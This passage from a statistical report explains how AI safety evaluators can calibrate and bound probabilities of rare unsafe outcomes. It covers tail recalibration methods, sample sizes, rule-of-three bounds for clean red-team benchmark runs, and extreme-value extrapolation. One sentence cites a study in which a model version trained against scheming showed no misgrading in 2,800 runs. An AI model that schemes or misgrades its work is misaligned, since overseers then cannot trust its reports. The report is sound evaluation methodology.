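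Pion and Vazquez also tested versions of tcGP that corrected only occurrence or only severity. On the two-dimensional Goldstein–Price function, correcting occurrence alone worked about as well as correcting both, and better than correcting severity alone. This makes sense because expected improvement depends heavily on the total probability of beating the current best value.

The results for Ackley, a function with many local minima, are harder to interpret because the paper's account is inconsistent. According to one sentence, correcting occurrence alone improved the search in four dimensions. According to the next, neither partial correction improved on the uncorrected model. The appendix supports only part of the first sentence. On fixed datasets, with the threshold at the best 5% of observed values, it gives these errors for Ackley:

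| Correction | Occurrence error (percentage points) | Severity error (0 is perfect, 1 is worst) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 0.29 |
| Occurrence only | 1.1 | 0.42 |
| Severity only | 16 | 0.22 |
| Both | 2.5 | 0.28 |

Each partial correction improved its own target and made the other worse. Correcting severity alone did especially large damage, since only about 5% of the search space lies beyond this threshold. But the appendix has no search results for the partial corrections, so it cannot resolve the contradiction. The evidence for putting occurrence first therefore comes mostly from Goldstein–Price.

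The paper is also inconsistent about how much the full method, tcGP, helps on Ackley. It describes tcGP's gains there as the largest of any method, then lists Ackley among the functions where the gains were small. Differences in set-up may explain this. In ten dimensions, a method that recalibrates during the search did best, and in four dimensions, tcGP's gains were modest when the optimiser chose points by a different rule.

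The appendix also reports calibration at the best value in each dataset, a more extreme level than the one at which tcGP was fitted. With the fitting threshold at the best 5%, tcGP reduced both occurrence and severity errors on all five functions tested, but the remaining errors could still be very large. For Goldstein–Price, the occurrence error fell from 20 to 12 percentage points. With 60 random points, the chance that a new random point beats the best of them averages 1 in 61, or 1.6%, so with a 12-point error the corrected forecasts were still around 14%. An optimiser can work well with such forecasts if they rank the candidate points correctly, but a safety evaluator who needs the probability itself could not use them.

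### Tail penalties for wind forecasts

The wind study comes closest to ordinary forecasting practice. Wessel and colleagues used UK Met Office forecasts issued three days ahead for 124 weather stations. They trained on data from April 2019 to December 2020 and tested on data from January 2021 to March 2022. They set the threshold at 12.5 m/s, roughly the 97.5th percentile.

They trained three types of model on the CRPS: a simple linear model, a neural network that outputs a truncated normal distribution, and a generative network that outputs 250 samples. They trained each network 100 times, changing only the random seed. The 100 truncated-normal networks had almost the same accuracy and overall calibration, but some were reasonably calibrated for high winds and others were severely miscalibrated. A developer who chose among these networks by overall score would have picked their tail behaviour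 more or less at random.

The researchers then added one of three penalties to the training objective. The table shows how each penalty, at the same weight, changed the errors on the test data. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Model | Penalty | Change in tail error | Change in overall calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Overall miscalibration | +10% | −17% |
| Linear | Tail miscalibration | −65% | +187% |
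| Linear | Tail-weighted CRPS | −45% | +14% |
| Truncated-normal network | Overall miscalibration | +59% | −41% |
| Truncated-normal network | Tail miscalibration | −2% | +16% |
| Truncated-normal network | Tail-weighted CRPS | −49% | −10% |
| Generative network | Overall miscalibration | −33% | −15% |
| Generative network | Tail miscalibration | −57% | +42% |
| Generative network | Tail-weighted CRPS | −49% | −1% |

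The penalty on overall miscalibration is the closest equivalent here to global recalibration. It improved overall calibration in all three models but made tail calibration worse in two. The generative network was the exception, probably because the penalty widened its forecasts, so fewer observations fell outside the range of its 250 samples.

Penalising tail miscalibration clearly worsened forecasts of ordinary winds. In the linear model, the overall calibration error rose by 187% and the CRPS became 4.8% worse. However, the overall error had been small to begin with, and the tail error fell by more in absolute terms. The tail-weighted CRPS was the better compromise. It reduced the tail error by 45% to 49% in every model, with little or no loss of overall calibration.

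Wessel and colleagues also tried penalising severity errors alone. The excess PIT values became more uniform, but every other measure became much worse. This result and those for tcGP are good evidence against correcting severity without also controlling occurrence.

Networks whose original forecasts had large tail errors improved most, while some that were already well calibrated in the tail became slightly worse. PostTail's simulated forecasts also became slightly worse when they had no error to correct.

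### The case for global recalibration

Global recalibration lowered the mean global error from 5.0 to 3.2 points across the regression datasets and training objectives, while PostTail lowered it only to 4.7. Global recalibration also improved the average CRPS by about 1%, and PostTail left it unchanged. An evaluator who cares about the whole range of harm, including mild harm, therefore has good reason to prefer global recalibration.

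A global map also has more data. With 20,000 office tasks, it can estimate its correction near the 99th percentile from about 200 high PIT values, even if none of the tasks ended in an unsafe outcome. PostTail would make no correction in that case. If the forecasts have one general fault, such as being too narrow everywhere, the ordinary cases contain useful information about the tail, and a method that corrects severity using only exceedances discards it.

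Global calibration is enough when every forecast gives the same probability of exceeding the threshold. The threshold is then at the same PIT level in every case, so uniform PIT values guarantee the right number of exceedances and uniform excess PIT values. Global recalibration becomes unreliable in the tail when forecast risks differ widely between cases, as they do for the office agent.

### Relevance to rare unsafe behaviour

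None of these experiments used harm scores from an AI system, and their events were not very rare. Shahroudi and Kull set their threshold at the 90th percentile, so about one case in ten exceeded it. The power plant dataset had 1,723 calibration cases, including between 153 and 183 exceedances. At the office agent's rate of 0.25%, a sample of that size would contain about four. The wind threshold is exceeded less often, but Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that even their exceedances don't necessarily correspond to harmful weather. They would have preferred a higher threshold but lacked the data for one.

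The optimisation results are the weakest evidence for AI evaluations, because Pion and Vazquez assume outcomes without randomness and their benchmarks measure search speed more directly than the accuracy of the probabilities.

PostTail's results on the larger datasets are a reasonable argument for correcting the tail separately when an evaluator has a hundred or more unsafe outcomes and forecasts that vary widely between tasks. With a dozen unsafe outcomes, the experiments give little reason to expect a separate tail correction to beat a global map. The evaluator could fit both and compare them on the test set, but a test set with equally few unsafe outcomes would probably not show which was better.

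## How many unsafe events a trustworthy estimate needs

Recalibration can't make up for a shortage of unsafe events. Its estimate of the overall rate of unsafe outcomes is the frequency the evaluators already observed, and the precision of that frequency depends almost entirely on m, the number of exceedances.

### Why the corrected average equals the observed frequency

The reason is the free intercept c in PostTail's occurrence map. Let eᵢ be 1 if case i is an exceedance and 0 if it is not, and let rᵢ be the corrected probability for that case. The maximum-likelihood fit chooses a, b and c to maximise

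Σ [eᵢ ln rᵢ + (1 − eᵢ) ln(1 − rᵢ)].

The intercept c shifts the log odds of every case by the same amount, so a small increase in c raises rᵢ by rᵢ(1 − rᵢ) times that increase. The slope of the whole sum with respect to c then simplifies to Σ(eᵢ − rᵢ). At the maximum the slope is zero, which gives

Σ rᵢ = Σ eᵢ = m.

The average corrected probability is therefore m/n, whatever the original forecasts were. If the office forecaster's probabilities had all been ten times lower, the corrected average would still be 50/20,000, or 0.25%. Isotonic regression has the same property, because each step of its curve is the exceedance frequency in one group of cases.

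When exceedances are rare, the standard deviation of their count m is about √m, so the estimated rate m/n, where n is the number of cases, has a relative standard error of about 1/√m. That is 14% for 50 exceedances and 45% for five. The number of safe cases hardly affects this, so 50 exceedances give about the same relative precision in 20,000 cases as in two million.

### Adding unscored episodes

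Evaluators often have many more tasks than they can run and score. They can still compute a corrected forecast for every unscored task, but averaging even a million of these forecasts makes the estimated rate only slightly more precise. The larger pool shows the mix of tasks more exactly. If hazardous tasks make up 5.2% of the pool instead of the 5% in the calibration sample, the estimate moves from 0.25% to 0.26%. But how often hazardous tasks go wrong must still be estimated from 38 exceedances in 1,000 runs, because the unscored tasks add no information about it.

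Let P be the corrected probability for a randomly chosen task and p its average. If the corrected forecasts are calibrated, an unlimited pool removes this share of the variance:

Var(P) / (p(1 − p)).

For the office agent, this ratio is 0.0000663/0.00249, or about 2.7%. The standard error falls by only 1.3%, the same reduction the evaluators would get by scoring about 550 more episodes.

This limit applies to every method, not only PostTail. Chen, Guo and Li (2026) show in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that combining a few scored cases with many predictions reduces the number of scored cases needed by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between prediction and outcome. For calibrated forecasts of a yes/no event, the squared correlation equals the ratio above. When the unscored pool is very large, no estimator that is unbiased in large samples can do better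 with the same predictions.

A squared correlation of 0.5 would halve the number of scored cases needed, but forecasts of rare harm fall far below that unless some tasks have a high chance of an unsafe outcome. The squared correlation is never higher than the highest corrected probability of any task. If no task has more than a 5% chance of an unsafe outcome, even an unlimited pool removes less than 5% of the variance.

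Yes/no predictions can make an estimate worse if evaluators rely on them fully. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) gives the highest error rate at which such predictions still help. That rate is 25% when half of all outcomes are positive and about 9.5% when one in ten is. The same calculation for the office agent gives about 0.25%, which is the error rate of a model that labels every episode safe.

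### What recalibration adds

Recalibration is still useful for two things that m/n doesn't provide. The first is a probability for each kind of task. The overall rate is 0.25%, but the rate is 0.063% for routine tasks and 3.8% for hazardous ones. These two estimates are less certain than the overall rate because each depends on fewer exceedances. The 95% interval is 0.03% to 0.11% for routine tasks and 2.7% to 5.2% for hazardous ones.

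The second is an estimate for a different mix of tasks. If hazardous tasks rise from 5% to 20% of the total, the corrected forecasts average 0.8 × 0.063% + 0.2 × 3.8% = 0.81%. An evaluator who kept using m/n would still report 0.25%, less than a third of that. The new estimate relies on the risk within each group staying the same. Its relative error is about 15%, and it depends mainly on the 38 hazardous exceedances. For a mix with only routine tasks, the estimate would depend on 12 exceedances and have a relative error of about 29%.

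### Intervals for rare rates

The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails for small counts. For five exceedances in 2,000 cases it runs from 0.03% to 0.47%, and for no exceedances it has zero width. The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this by using exact binomial probabilities. Its upper end is the rate at which the observed count or a lower one would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower end is the rate at which the observed count or a higher one would.

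| Exceedances | Cases | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20,000 | 0.25% | 0.19% to 0.33% |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.25% | 0.08% to 0.58% |
| 0 | 20,000 | 0% | below 0.015% |

The last row is a one-sided 95% bound. A model with an unsafe rate of p produces no exceedance in n independent cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the classic warning that observing no events does not show that the risk is zero.

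*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to safety benchmarks. A clean result on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the true rate. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would still get a clean result 59% of the time. Reducing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, or about 30,000 if the true rate is 0.01%.

Kaur also asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose an evaluator is unsure whether the unsafe rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. A clean run of 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it only slightly favours the lower rate. Shifting the odds tenfold takes about 4,600 clean prompts, compared with 458 when the candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%. Clean benchmark results can therefore be good evidence about fairly common harms but almost no evidence about rare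 ones.

A test that finds no unsafe events doesn't give an informative lower limit on their probability either. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which no harmful sample appeared, so the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval was zero and the results were compatible with a model that never fails.

An evaluator needs about 100 exceedances to get a standard error of 10% of the estimate, which gives a 95% interval extending about 20% either way. Observing that many takes about a million cases if the rate is one in 10,000, and about 100 million if it is one in a million.

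Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the small coding task of comparing secret tokens without leaking information through running time. Two thousand attempts typically produced no failure, either before or after fine-tuning, so they could not tell whether the training had helped. They needed a few hundred thousand attempts in total to confirm that it had. They also cite a study in which a version of o4-mini trained against scheming showed no misgrading in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.11%, or one run in 930.

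Comparing two models also takes many unsafe events. Kaur calculates that if one model's unsafe rate is 1% and another's is 0.5%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 3,700 prompts per model. Those prompts would produce about 37 unsafe outcomes from the first model and 18 from the second. If both rates were 100 times lower, the test would need about the same number of unsafe outcomes, and so roughly 100 times as many prompts.

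### How uncertain the severity map is

Shahroudi and Kull bound the error in the severity curve, which depends on the exceedances alone, with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. With 95% confidence, the observed share H(u) differs from the true share by no more than

√(ln(40) / 2m)

at every level u at once.

| Exceedances | Largest error in H(u) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.30 |
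| 50 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.14 |
| 500 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 |

PostTail's blend with λ = 0.9 reduces these errors by a tenth but adds a bias of up to a tenth of the distance between the true curve and the diagonal.

In the office example, 40% of exceedances fell in the worst fifth of the predicted tail. The bound for 50 exceedances puts the true share between 21% and 59%. An evaluator who had chosen that fifth in advance could use an ordinary binomial interval, which runs from 26% to 55%. Under either interval, the true share could be anywhere from slightly above the forecast 20% to almost three times that forecast.

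The rate of the worst outcomes is also less certain than the rate of all unsafe outcomes. Twenty of the 20,000 episodes fell in the worst fifth, so the 95% interval for their rate is 0.06% to 0.15%. Events become fewer as severity rises, and the evaluator must extrapolate beyond the most severe event observed.

### Corrections fitted to very few exceedances

Shahroudi and Kull tested whether a tail correction helps when exceedances are scarce. They simulated calibration samples with an average of 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 or 200 exceedances, at exceedance rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The original forecasts had no error, a moderate error or a strong error. They repeated each combination 50 times and tested the corrected forecasts on new samples with about 500 exceedances.

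The full correction was compared with one that shrinks towards the original forecasts. With m exceedances, the shrunken version gives the fitted map a weight of m/(m + 50) and the original forecast the rest. The fitted map therefore gets about 9% of the weight with five exceedances, 50% with 50 and 80% with 200.

In the first part of the study, only severity could be wrong. When the forecasts had no error, full corrections based on about five exceedances increased the severity error by 11 to 15 percentage points. Shrinkage cut the increase to less than half a percentage point. When the forecasts had a moderate error, full corrections still increased the severity error with five exceedances, but every method reduced it with about 20. When the forecasts had a strong error, every method reduced the severity error even with five exceedances.

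The second part corrected occurrence and severity together, using a smooth severity curve instead of PostTail's stepped one. The table shows the change in tail error (TMCB), in percentage points, with about five exceedances.

| Error in the original forecasts | Full correction | Correction with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| None | +26.1 | +0.75 |
| Moderate | +2.3 | −5.6 |
| Strong | Improved | Improved |

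In the strong case, only the shrunken correction also improved the tail-weighted CRPS. With about 200 exceedances, the full correction reduced tail error the most.

A full correction based on five exceedances is therefore risky unless the forecasts are badly wrong. Shrinkage makes it much safer, but corrects too little when the sample has already shown a large occurrence error. For the office agent, the weight would be 50/100, so the corrected average would be 0.175%, halfway between the forecast 0.10% and the observed 0.25%. That is below the whole 95% interval for the true rate. Shahroudi and Kull chose the constant 50 in advance for this experiment and don't recommend it as a general rule. For the office agent, it would make more sense to shrink the severity map but not the occurrence map.

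A handful of exceedances is also too few to fit the occurrence map's parameters reliably. Shahroudi and Kull mention a simpler alternative that multiplies the odds of every forecast by one constant, and five exceedances would rarely justify a more complex correction. Using one constant matches the forecasts to the overall rate and keeps the ranking of the tasks, but it can't correct routine and hazardous tasks by different factors.

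PostTail leaves forecasts unchanged when there are no exceedances, even if the data clearly contradict them. If the office agent had produced no unsafe outcome in 20,000 episodes, the average forecast would still be 0.10%, nearly seven times the upper bound of 0.015%. The maximum-likelihood fit would be no better, because it would push every corrected probability towards zero. The evaluator should then report the upper bound and say that the forecasts are too high.

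Pion and Vazquez handle scarcity by limiting how rare the calibration event can become. tcGP lowers its threshold as the optimiser finds better values, but only if at least an estimated 1.5% of the search space lies below the new threshold. The office agent's unsafe rate is a sixth of that minimum, yet its sample has 50 exceedances. In a 200-point dataset, 1.5% is only three points. A minimum share is a reasonable safeguard for small datasets, but a safety evaluator with thousands of cases would do better to set a minimum count.

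### Passing a test with few exceedances

With few exceedances, wrong severity forecasts pass a uniformity test on the excess PIT values almost as often as right ones, so a pass is weak evidence that the forecasts are right.

A power calculation shows how often a test would catch a given error. Shahroudi and Kull's simulation includes a moderate error and a strong one, both suitable for this calculation. Under the moderate error, the share of exceedances with an excess PIT value of u or less is u^1.5, so 28% of exceedances fall in the worst fifth of the predicted tail instead of 20%. Under the strong error, the share is u², and 36% fall in the worst fifth.

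The table gives the approximate power, at the 5% level, of the five-bin chi-square test from the office example and of the most powerful test possible. The latter adds up −ln Z over the exceedances, where Z is the excess PIT value, and rejects uniformity if the total is too small. The evaluator would need to know the form and direction of the error in advance to choose this test, so a real test will usually do worse.

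| Exceedances | Moderate error: five bins | Moderate error: best possible | Strong error: five bins | Strong error: best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | too few | 18% | too few | 36% |
| 20 | 20% | 52% | 50% | 92% |
| 50 | 46% | 88% | 91% | over 99% |
| 100 | 79% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

With five exceedances, even the best possible test misses the moderate error 82% of the time. Correct forecasts pass 95% of the time, so a pass is only 1.16 times as likely when the forecasts are correct as when they have this error. With 100 exceedances and the five-bin test, a pass is about 4.5 times as likely when the forecasts are correct. That is meaningful evidence, though an evaluator who strongly doubted the forecasts before the test should still have some doubt after a pass.

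Tests of occurrence have the same weakness. If the forecasts imply five exceedances but the true average is ten, a two-sided test at the 5% level fails to detect the error 58% of the time. The evaluator should therefore report an interval for the occurrence ratio with the test result. If the forecasts imply five exceedances and five occur, the interval runs from 0.3 to 2.3, which shows how little the sample rules out.

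### Rules of thumb from medicine

Medical statisticians have studied a similar problem, because doctors often use predicted risks of uncommon outcomes. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, repeatedly drew samples of different sizes from a large dataset and used them to test six published models. They recommend at least 100 events, and ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites advice to have more than 250 events, and as many non-events, to detect small but important errors.

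*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) shows how widely estimates can vary with fewer events. It simulated 100 studies of a model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will get worse. Each study had 100 patients and about 43 events. Although the predictions were correct by construction, the estimated risk for patients with a predicted risk below 5% ranged from about 0 to 30% across the studies.

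Riley and colleagues treat 100 and 200 as starting points, because precision also depends on how the predicted risks are spread. They recommend choosing the interval width first and calculating the sample size from it. These rules are for yes/no outcomes, so they apply to whether an event occurs. For severity, the curve could still be off by 0.14 with 100 exceedances.

The test set needs its own events. If the evaluators held out another 5,000 office episodes to check the corrected forecasts, they would expect about 12 exceedances at the observed rate. With so few, even a perfect correction could easily produce an occurrence ratio from 0.5 to 1.6. Moving episodes from the calibration sample to the test set would improve the check but make the correction less precise.

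*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) describes the same conflict in a clinical application. Its method needed at least nine events to set a usable threshold, but the main calibration set of 31 cases had an expected 7.1 events. With 45 cases, 22% of random splits still contained too few events, and fewer cases remained for testing. Cross-validation can ease the conflict by using each case in turn for fitting and for testing. But it adds no events, so the evaluator still can't measure the overall rate more precisely than 1/√m.

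### Repeated outputs to the same prompt

All the calculations so far assume independent cases. Several outputs to one prompt are not independent, because they share whatever makes the prompt dangerous.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends either averaging the outputs for each prompt before calculating the standard error or using a formula that allows for correlation within groups. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the corrected standard error for one Anthropic model was three times the naive one. On MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, it was almost twice the naive one.

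Kaur gives a simple approximation. If every prompt has k outputs and the correlation between them is ρ, the effective number of cases is

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

With 25 outputs per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is only 29% of the nominal one.

In the earlier example, where one prompt in ten had a 10% chance of an unsafe output, the correlation is 0.0009/0.0099, or about 0.09. The 100,000 outputs from 1,000 prompts therefore give about the same precision as 10,000 independent outputs. With 1,000 unsafe outputs expected, the relative error is about 10%, whereas it would be about 3% if all the outputs were independent.

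Results with no unsafe outputs need even more care. If 1,000 prompts with 100 outputs each produce nothing unsafe, the rule of three applied to all the outputs gives an upper bound of 0.003%. That bound is not safe to report, because the risk could come from a few prompts that almost always cause a failure. If such prompts made up 0.3% of the population, a sample of 1,000 would miss them all about 5% of the time. Without an assumption about how risk is spread across prompts, the bound is three divided by the number of prompts, or 0.3%. Extra outputs per prompt lower it only if the evaluator can show that the risk is not concentrated in a few prompts.

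Published results often leave out the information needed for these adjustments. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

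Reworded prompts are a harder case. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the responses to them as one group, which is a cautious default. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* found that harmless-looking rewrites could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. But grouping paraphrases does not assume that they carry equal risk, so the evaluator can still group them and estimate their correlation from the data.

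Clustering affects the severity checks too. The DKW bound and the usual uniformity tests assume independent excess PIT values, so 20 exceedances from two prompts should not count as 20 independent ones. The simplest solution is to run each prompt once, as in the office example. An evaluator who already has repeated outputs can resample whole prompts, with all their outputs, to get intervals for the occurrence ratio and the severity curve. Resampling won't work well if the exceedances come from only a few prompts.

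### What different numbers of events support

The table below assumes that cases are drawn independently from the stated prompt population and that the judge makes no errors. The second column gives the 95% interval for the true rate as a multiple of the observed rate, and the third gives the number of cases an evaluator would need if the true rate were one in 10,000. Evaluators have to change how they sample to get more events from fewer cases.

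| Unsafe events | True rate compared with observed rate | Cases needed at one in 10,000 | Largest error in the severity curve | What the evaluator can claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Upper bound of 3/n only | 30,000 for a bound of one in 10,000 | No estimate | The rate is probably below the bound. The sample has no evidence about severity and gives no basis for fitting a tail correction. |
| 5 | 0.3 to 2.3 times | 50,000 | 0.61 | The rate is known to within a factor of about three. One overall adjustment may be reasonable, with shrinkage. Passing a severity test means very little. |
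| 50 | 0.74 to 1.3 times | 500,000 | 0.19 | The rate is known to within about a third. The data can support separate rates for two very different groups and reveal a large severity error, but not a precise tail shape. |
| 500 | 0.91 to 1.1 times | 5 million | 0.06 | The rate is known to within about 10%. The data can support an occurrence map, a pooled severity map and separate checks for several groups with enough events each. |

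## Estimating the probability of outcomes worse than any observed

A sample with no unsafe outcomes gives an upper bound on their probability. Any estimate below that bound has to come from milder outcomes and an assumption about how quickly the probability falls as severity rises.

### Calibrating at a milder threshold

The usual approach is to calibrate at a lower threshold, where there are enough events, and extrapolate from there to the danger threshold. Suppose a safer version of the office agent completes 20,000 episodes, of which 200 score above 60 and none above 80. The probability of an unsafe outcome is

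Pr(Y > 80) = Pr(Y > 60) × Pr(Y > 80, given Y > 60).

The sample gives an estimate of 1% for the first factor, with a relative error of about 7%, but little information about the second. If 0.5% of scores above 60 also exceed 80, the unsafe rate is 1 in 20,000, and a sample of this size has a 37% chance of containing no unsafe outcome. If the share is 0.05%, the rate is 1 in 200,000, and the chance of observing none is 90%. The observed scores don't clearly distinguish these two cases, so the choice between them depends on the assumed shape of the tail.

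The optimisation method tcGP works this way because no observation can lie below the best value found so far. Pion and Vazquez fitted the calibration at thresholds marking the best 5%, 10% and 25% of observed values, then tested how well it held at the best value. For the six-dimensional Hartmann function, each dataset had 180 random points, so a new random point beats the best of them about 0.55% of the time.

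| Fitting threshold | Occurrence error at the best value (percentage points) | Severity error at the best value (0 is perfect, 1 is worst) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Best 25% | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Best 10% | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Best 5% | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Fitting at the best 25% gave a larger severity error than applying no correction. Fitting at the best 5% gave the lowest occurrence error, or tied for it, on all five test functions, and the lowest severity error on four. This is reasonable evidence for calibrating as close to the danger threshold as the data allow.

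It is weaker evidence that extrapolation works. On the Hartmann and Ackley functions, the correction increased the occurrence error at the 5% threshold but reduced it at the best value. Pion and Vazquez suggest that calibration at a moderate level can bring substantial gains at more extreme ones, but perhaps the fitted shape happened to suit these functions. The extrapolation was also only ninefold, from 5% to 0.55%, while an evaluator who calibrates at 1% and wants the probability of a one-in-a-million outcome has to extrapolate 10,000-fold.

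### The severity map beyond the largest observed value

PostTail can also calibrate at a milder threshold, but its severity map is a poor tool for extrapolation. In its formula, s(u) = (1 − λ)u + λH(u), the observed share H(u) equals 1 beyond the largest excess PIT value, so the corrected share of the tail beyond u is

1 − s(u) = (1 − λ)(1 − u).

Everywhere past the largest observation, the map multiplies the original forecast's conditional tail probability, 1 − u, by 1 − λ, even if the data show that the forecast was too optimistic. With Shahroudi and Kull's λ of 0.9, this removes nine-tenths of that probability.

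Suppose the largest excess PIT value among the original office agent's 50 exceedances is 0.985. The average forecast probability of an exceedance is 0.10%, so the worst hundredth of the predicted tail has a probability of 1 in 100,000. The occurrence map raises the probability of an exceedance to 0.25%, but the severity map cuts the share of exceedances in that worst hundredth from 1% to 0.1%. The recalibrated probability is therefore 0.25% × 0.1%, or 1 in 400,000.

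The correction lowered the estimated probability of the worst outcomes by a factor of four, even though exceedances were 2.5 times as common as forecast and those in the worst fifth of the tail were five times as common. If exceedances were spread evenly within that fifth, the probability of an outcome in the worst hundredth of the tail would be 1 in 20,000, which is 20 times the corrected estimate. Even then, a sample of 50 exceedances would have a 22% chance of containing no excess PIT value above 0.985.

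The usual calibration measures would hardly reflect this error. TMCB averages over the whole curve, and the error affects only the last 1.5% of it.

Changing λ doesn't solve the problem. With λ = 1, the corrected forecast gives zero probability to anything past the largest observation. Shahroudi and Kull's count-based weight, m/(m + 50), gives λ = 0.5 for 50 exceedances. If the evaluator applies this weight only to the severity map, the worst hundredth has a probability of 1 in 80,000, still only a quarter of the even-spread estimate. The reduction also grows as data accumulate, because λ moves towards 1. The affected region shrinks, since about 1/(m + 1) of the scale lies beyond the largest of m uniform values, but it contains the outcomes that matter most.

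### Replacing the end of the map

The simplest remedy is to choose a level in advance, such as the 80th percentile of the predicted tail, and stop following individual observations beyond it. There, the evaluator corrects only the total probability and keeps the forecast's shape. In the office example, 40% of exceedances fall beyond the 80th percentile. The worst hundredth of the predicted tail is a twentieth of the forecast's probability beyond that percentile, so it receives 2% of the exceedance probability, which again gives 1 in 20,000.

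Another option is a smooth curve, such as the cumulative curve of a beta distribution, which Shahroudi and Kull list among the possible replacements for the staircase. Two examples are s(u) = u² and s(u) = 1 − (1 − u)^0.7. The five bins of the office example contained 4, 6, 8, 12 and 20 exceedances. The first curve predicts 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18, and the second predicts about 7, 8, 9, 10 and 16. A chi-square test would not reject either curve. The second fits the largest value, 0.985, slightly less well, since it gives only a 7% chance that no value exceeds it.

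| Method | Probability of the worst hundredth of the predicted tail | Probability of the worst ten-thousandth |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| PostTail with λ = 0.9 | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 40 million |
| u² | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 − (1 − u)^0.7 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 250,000 |

Both curves avoid PostTail's error, but they differ by a factor of two at the worst hundredth and by a factor of eight at the worst ten-thousandth. The 50 exceedances are not enough to determine which curve is right. An evaluator who reports such a probability should therefore show the results of several curves that fit, or give only the upper bound. If the level was fixed before the test, observing no events in 20,000 episodes gives an upper bound of about 1 in 6,700.

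### Peaks over threshold

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, offers a reason to prefer one family of curves. In the 1970s Balkema, de Haan and Pickands proved that, for a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. Fitting this distribution to the exceedances is known as the peaks-over-threshold method. The formula for the chance that an exceedance goes more than x beyond the threshold is

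Pr(Y > t + x, given Y > t) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets how far exceedances typically go beyond the threshold, and the shape ξ sets how quickly the probability falls at larger distances. When ξ = 0, the formula becomes exp(−x/σ), so each further σ divides the probability by about 2.7. A positive ξ gives a heavy tail that falls much more slowly. With a negative ξ, the probability reaches zero at a distance of σ/|ξ| beyond the threshold.

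Suppose an agent makes purchases for a company and its severity score is the money it loses. In 20,000 episodes, 50 lose more than the threshold of $1,000. The evaluator estimates a scale of $1,000 and a shape of 0. They want the probability of losing more than $11,000, which is ten scale units beyond the threshold. For a maximum-likelihood fit, the standard error of the shape is about (1 + ξ)/√m, which is 0.14 with ξ = 0 and m = 50. The table shows how much the conditional probability changes if the true shape is two standard errors from the estimate and the estimated scale is correct.

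| Distance beyond the threshold | Shape −0.28 | Shape 0 | Shape 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 scale units | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 5 scale units | 0 | 0.007 | 0.04 |
| 10 scale units | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.009 |

The estimates differ by a factor of four at two scale units, and at ten they range from zero to nearly one in a hundred exceedances. Multiplying by the exceedance rate of 0.25% puts the probability of an $11,000 loss at about 1 in 9 million episodes for the central estimate and about 1 in 46,000 for the upper one. The table does not include the uncertainty in the estimated scale, which has a standard error of about 20%. Errors in the scale and the shape partly offset each other, because samples that give too high a shape tend to give too low a scale.

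Even with 500 exceedances, the estimated probability at ten scale units would range from practically zero to 0.0008. The evaluator can get more exceedances by lowering the threshold, but the theorem holds only for high thresholds, so the fit may reflect the shape of ordinary outcomes. A common compromise is to estimate the shape at many thresholds and use the lowest one above which it stays roughly constant. With 50 exceedances, the estimates are so noisy that almost any sequence of them could look constant.

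The shape also depends on whether the evaluator pools the tasks. In Allen and colleagues' example of the misinformed forecaster, every outcome has an exponential tail, which has a shape of 0. But the chance that a pooled outcome exceeds t is 1/(1 + t), which is a generalised Pareto tail with a shape of 1. An evaluator who assumed an exponential tail for the pooled outcomes would badly underestimate the probability of extreme outcomes.

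An evaluator with a forecast for each task can account for these differences by fitting the formula to −ln(1 − Z), where Z is the excess PIT value. If the severity forecasts are right, these values have a scale of 1 and a shape of 0. The fitted curve is a severity map that extends beyond the data. The curve 1 − (1 − u)^0.7 in the previous table is one such map, with a scale of 1/0.7 and a shape of 0.

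### Bounded scores and separate causes

The office agent's score can't exceed 100, so at most 20 points lie beyond the threshold. An unrestricted fit could easily give a positive probability to a score of 110. Fixing the end of the tail at 100 prevents this and leaves only one unknown, k:

Pr(Y > 80 + x, given Y > 80) = (1 − x/20)^k.

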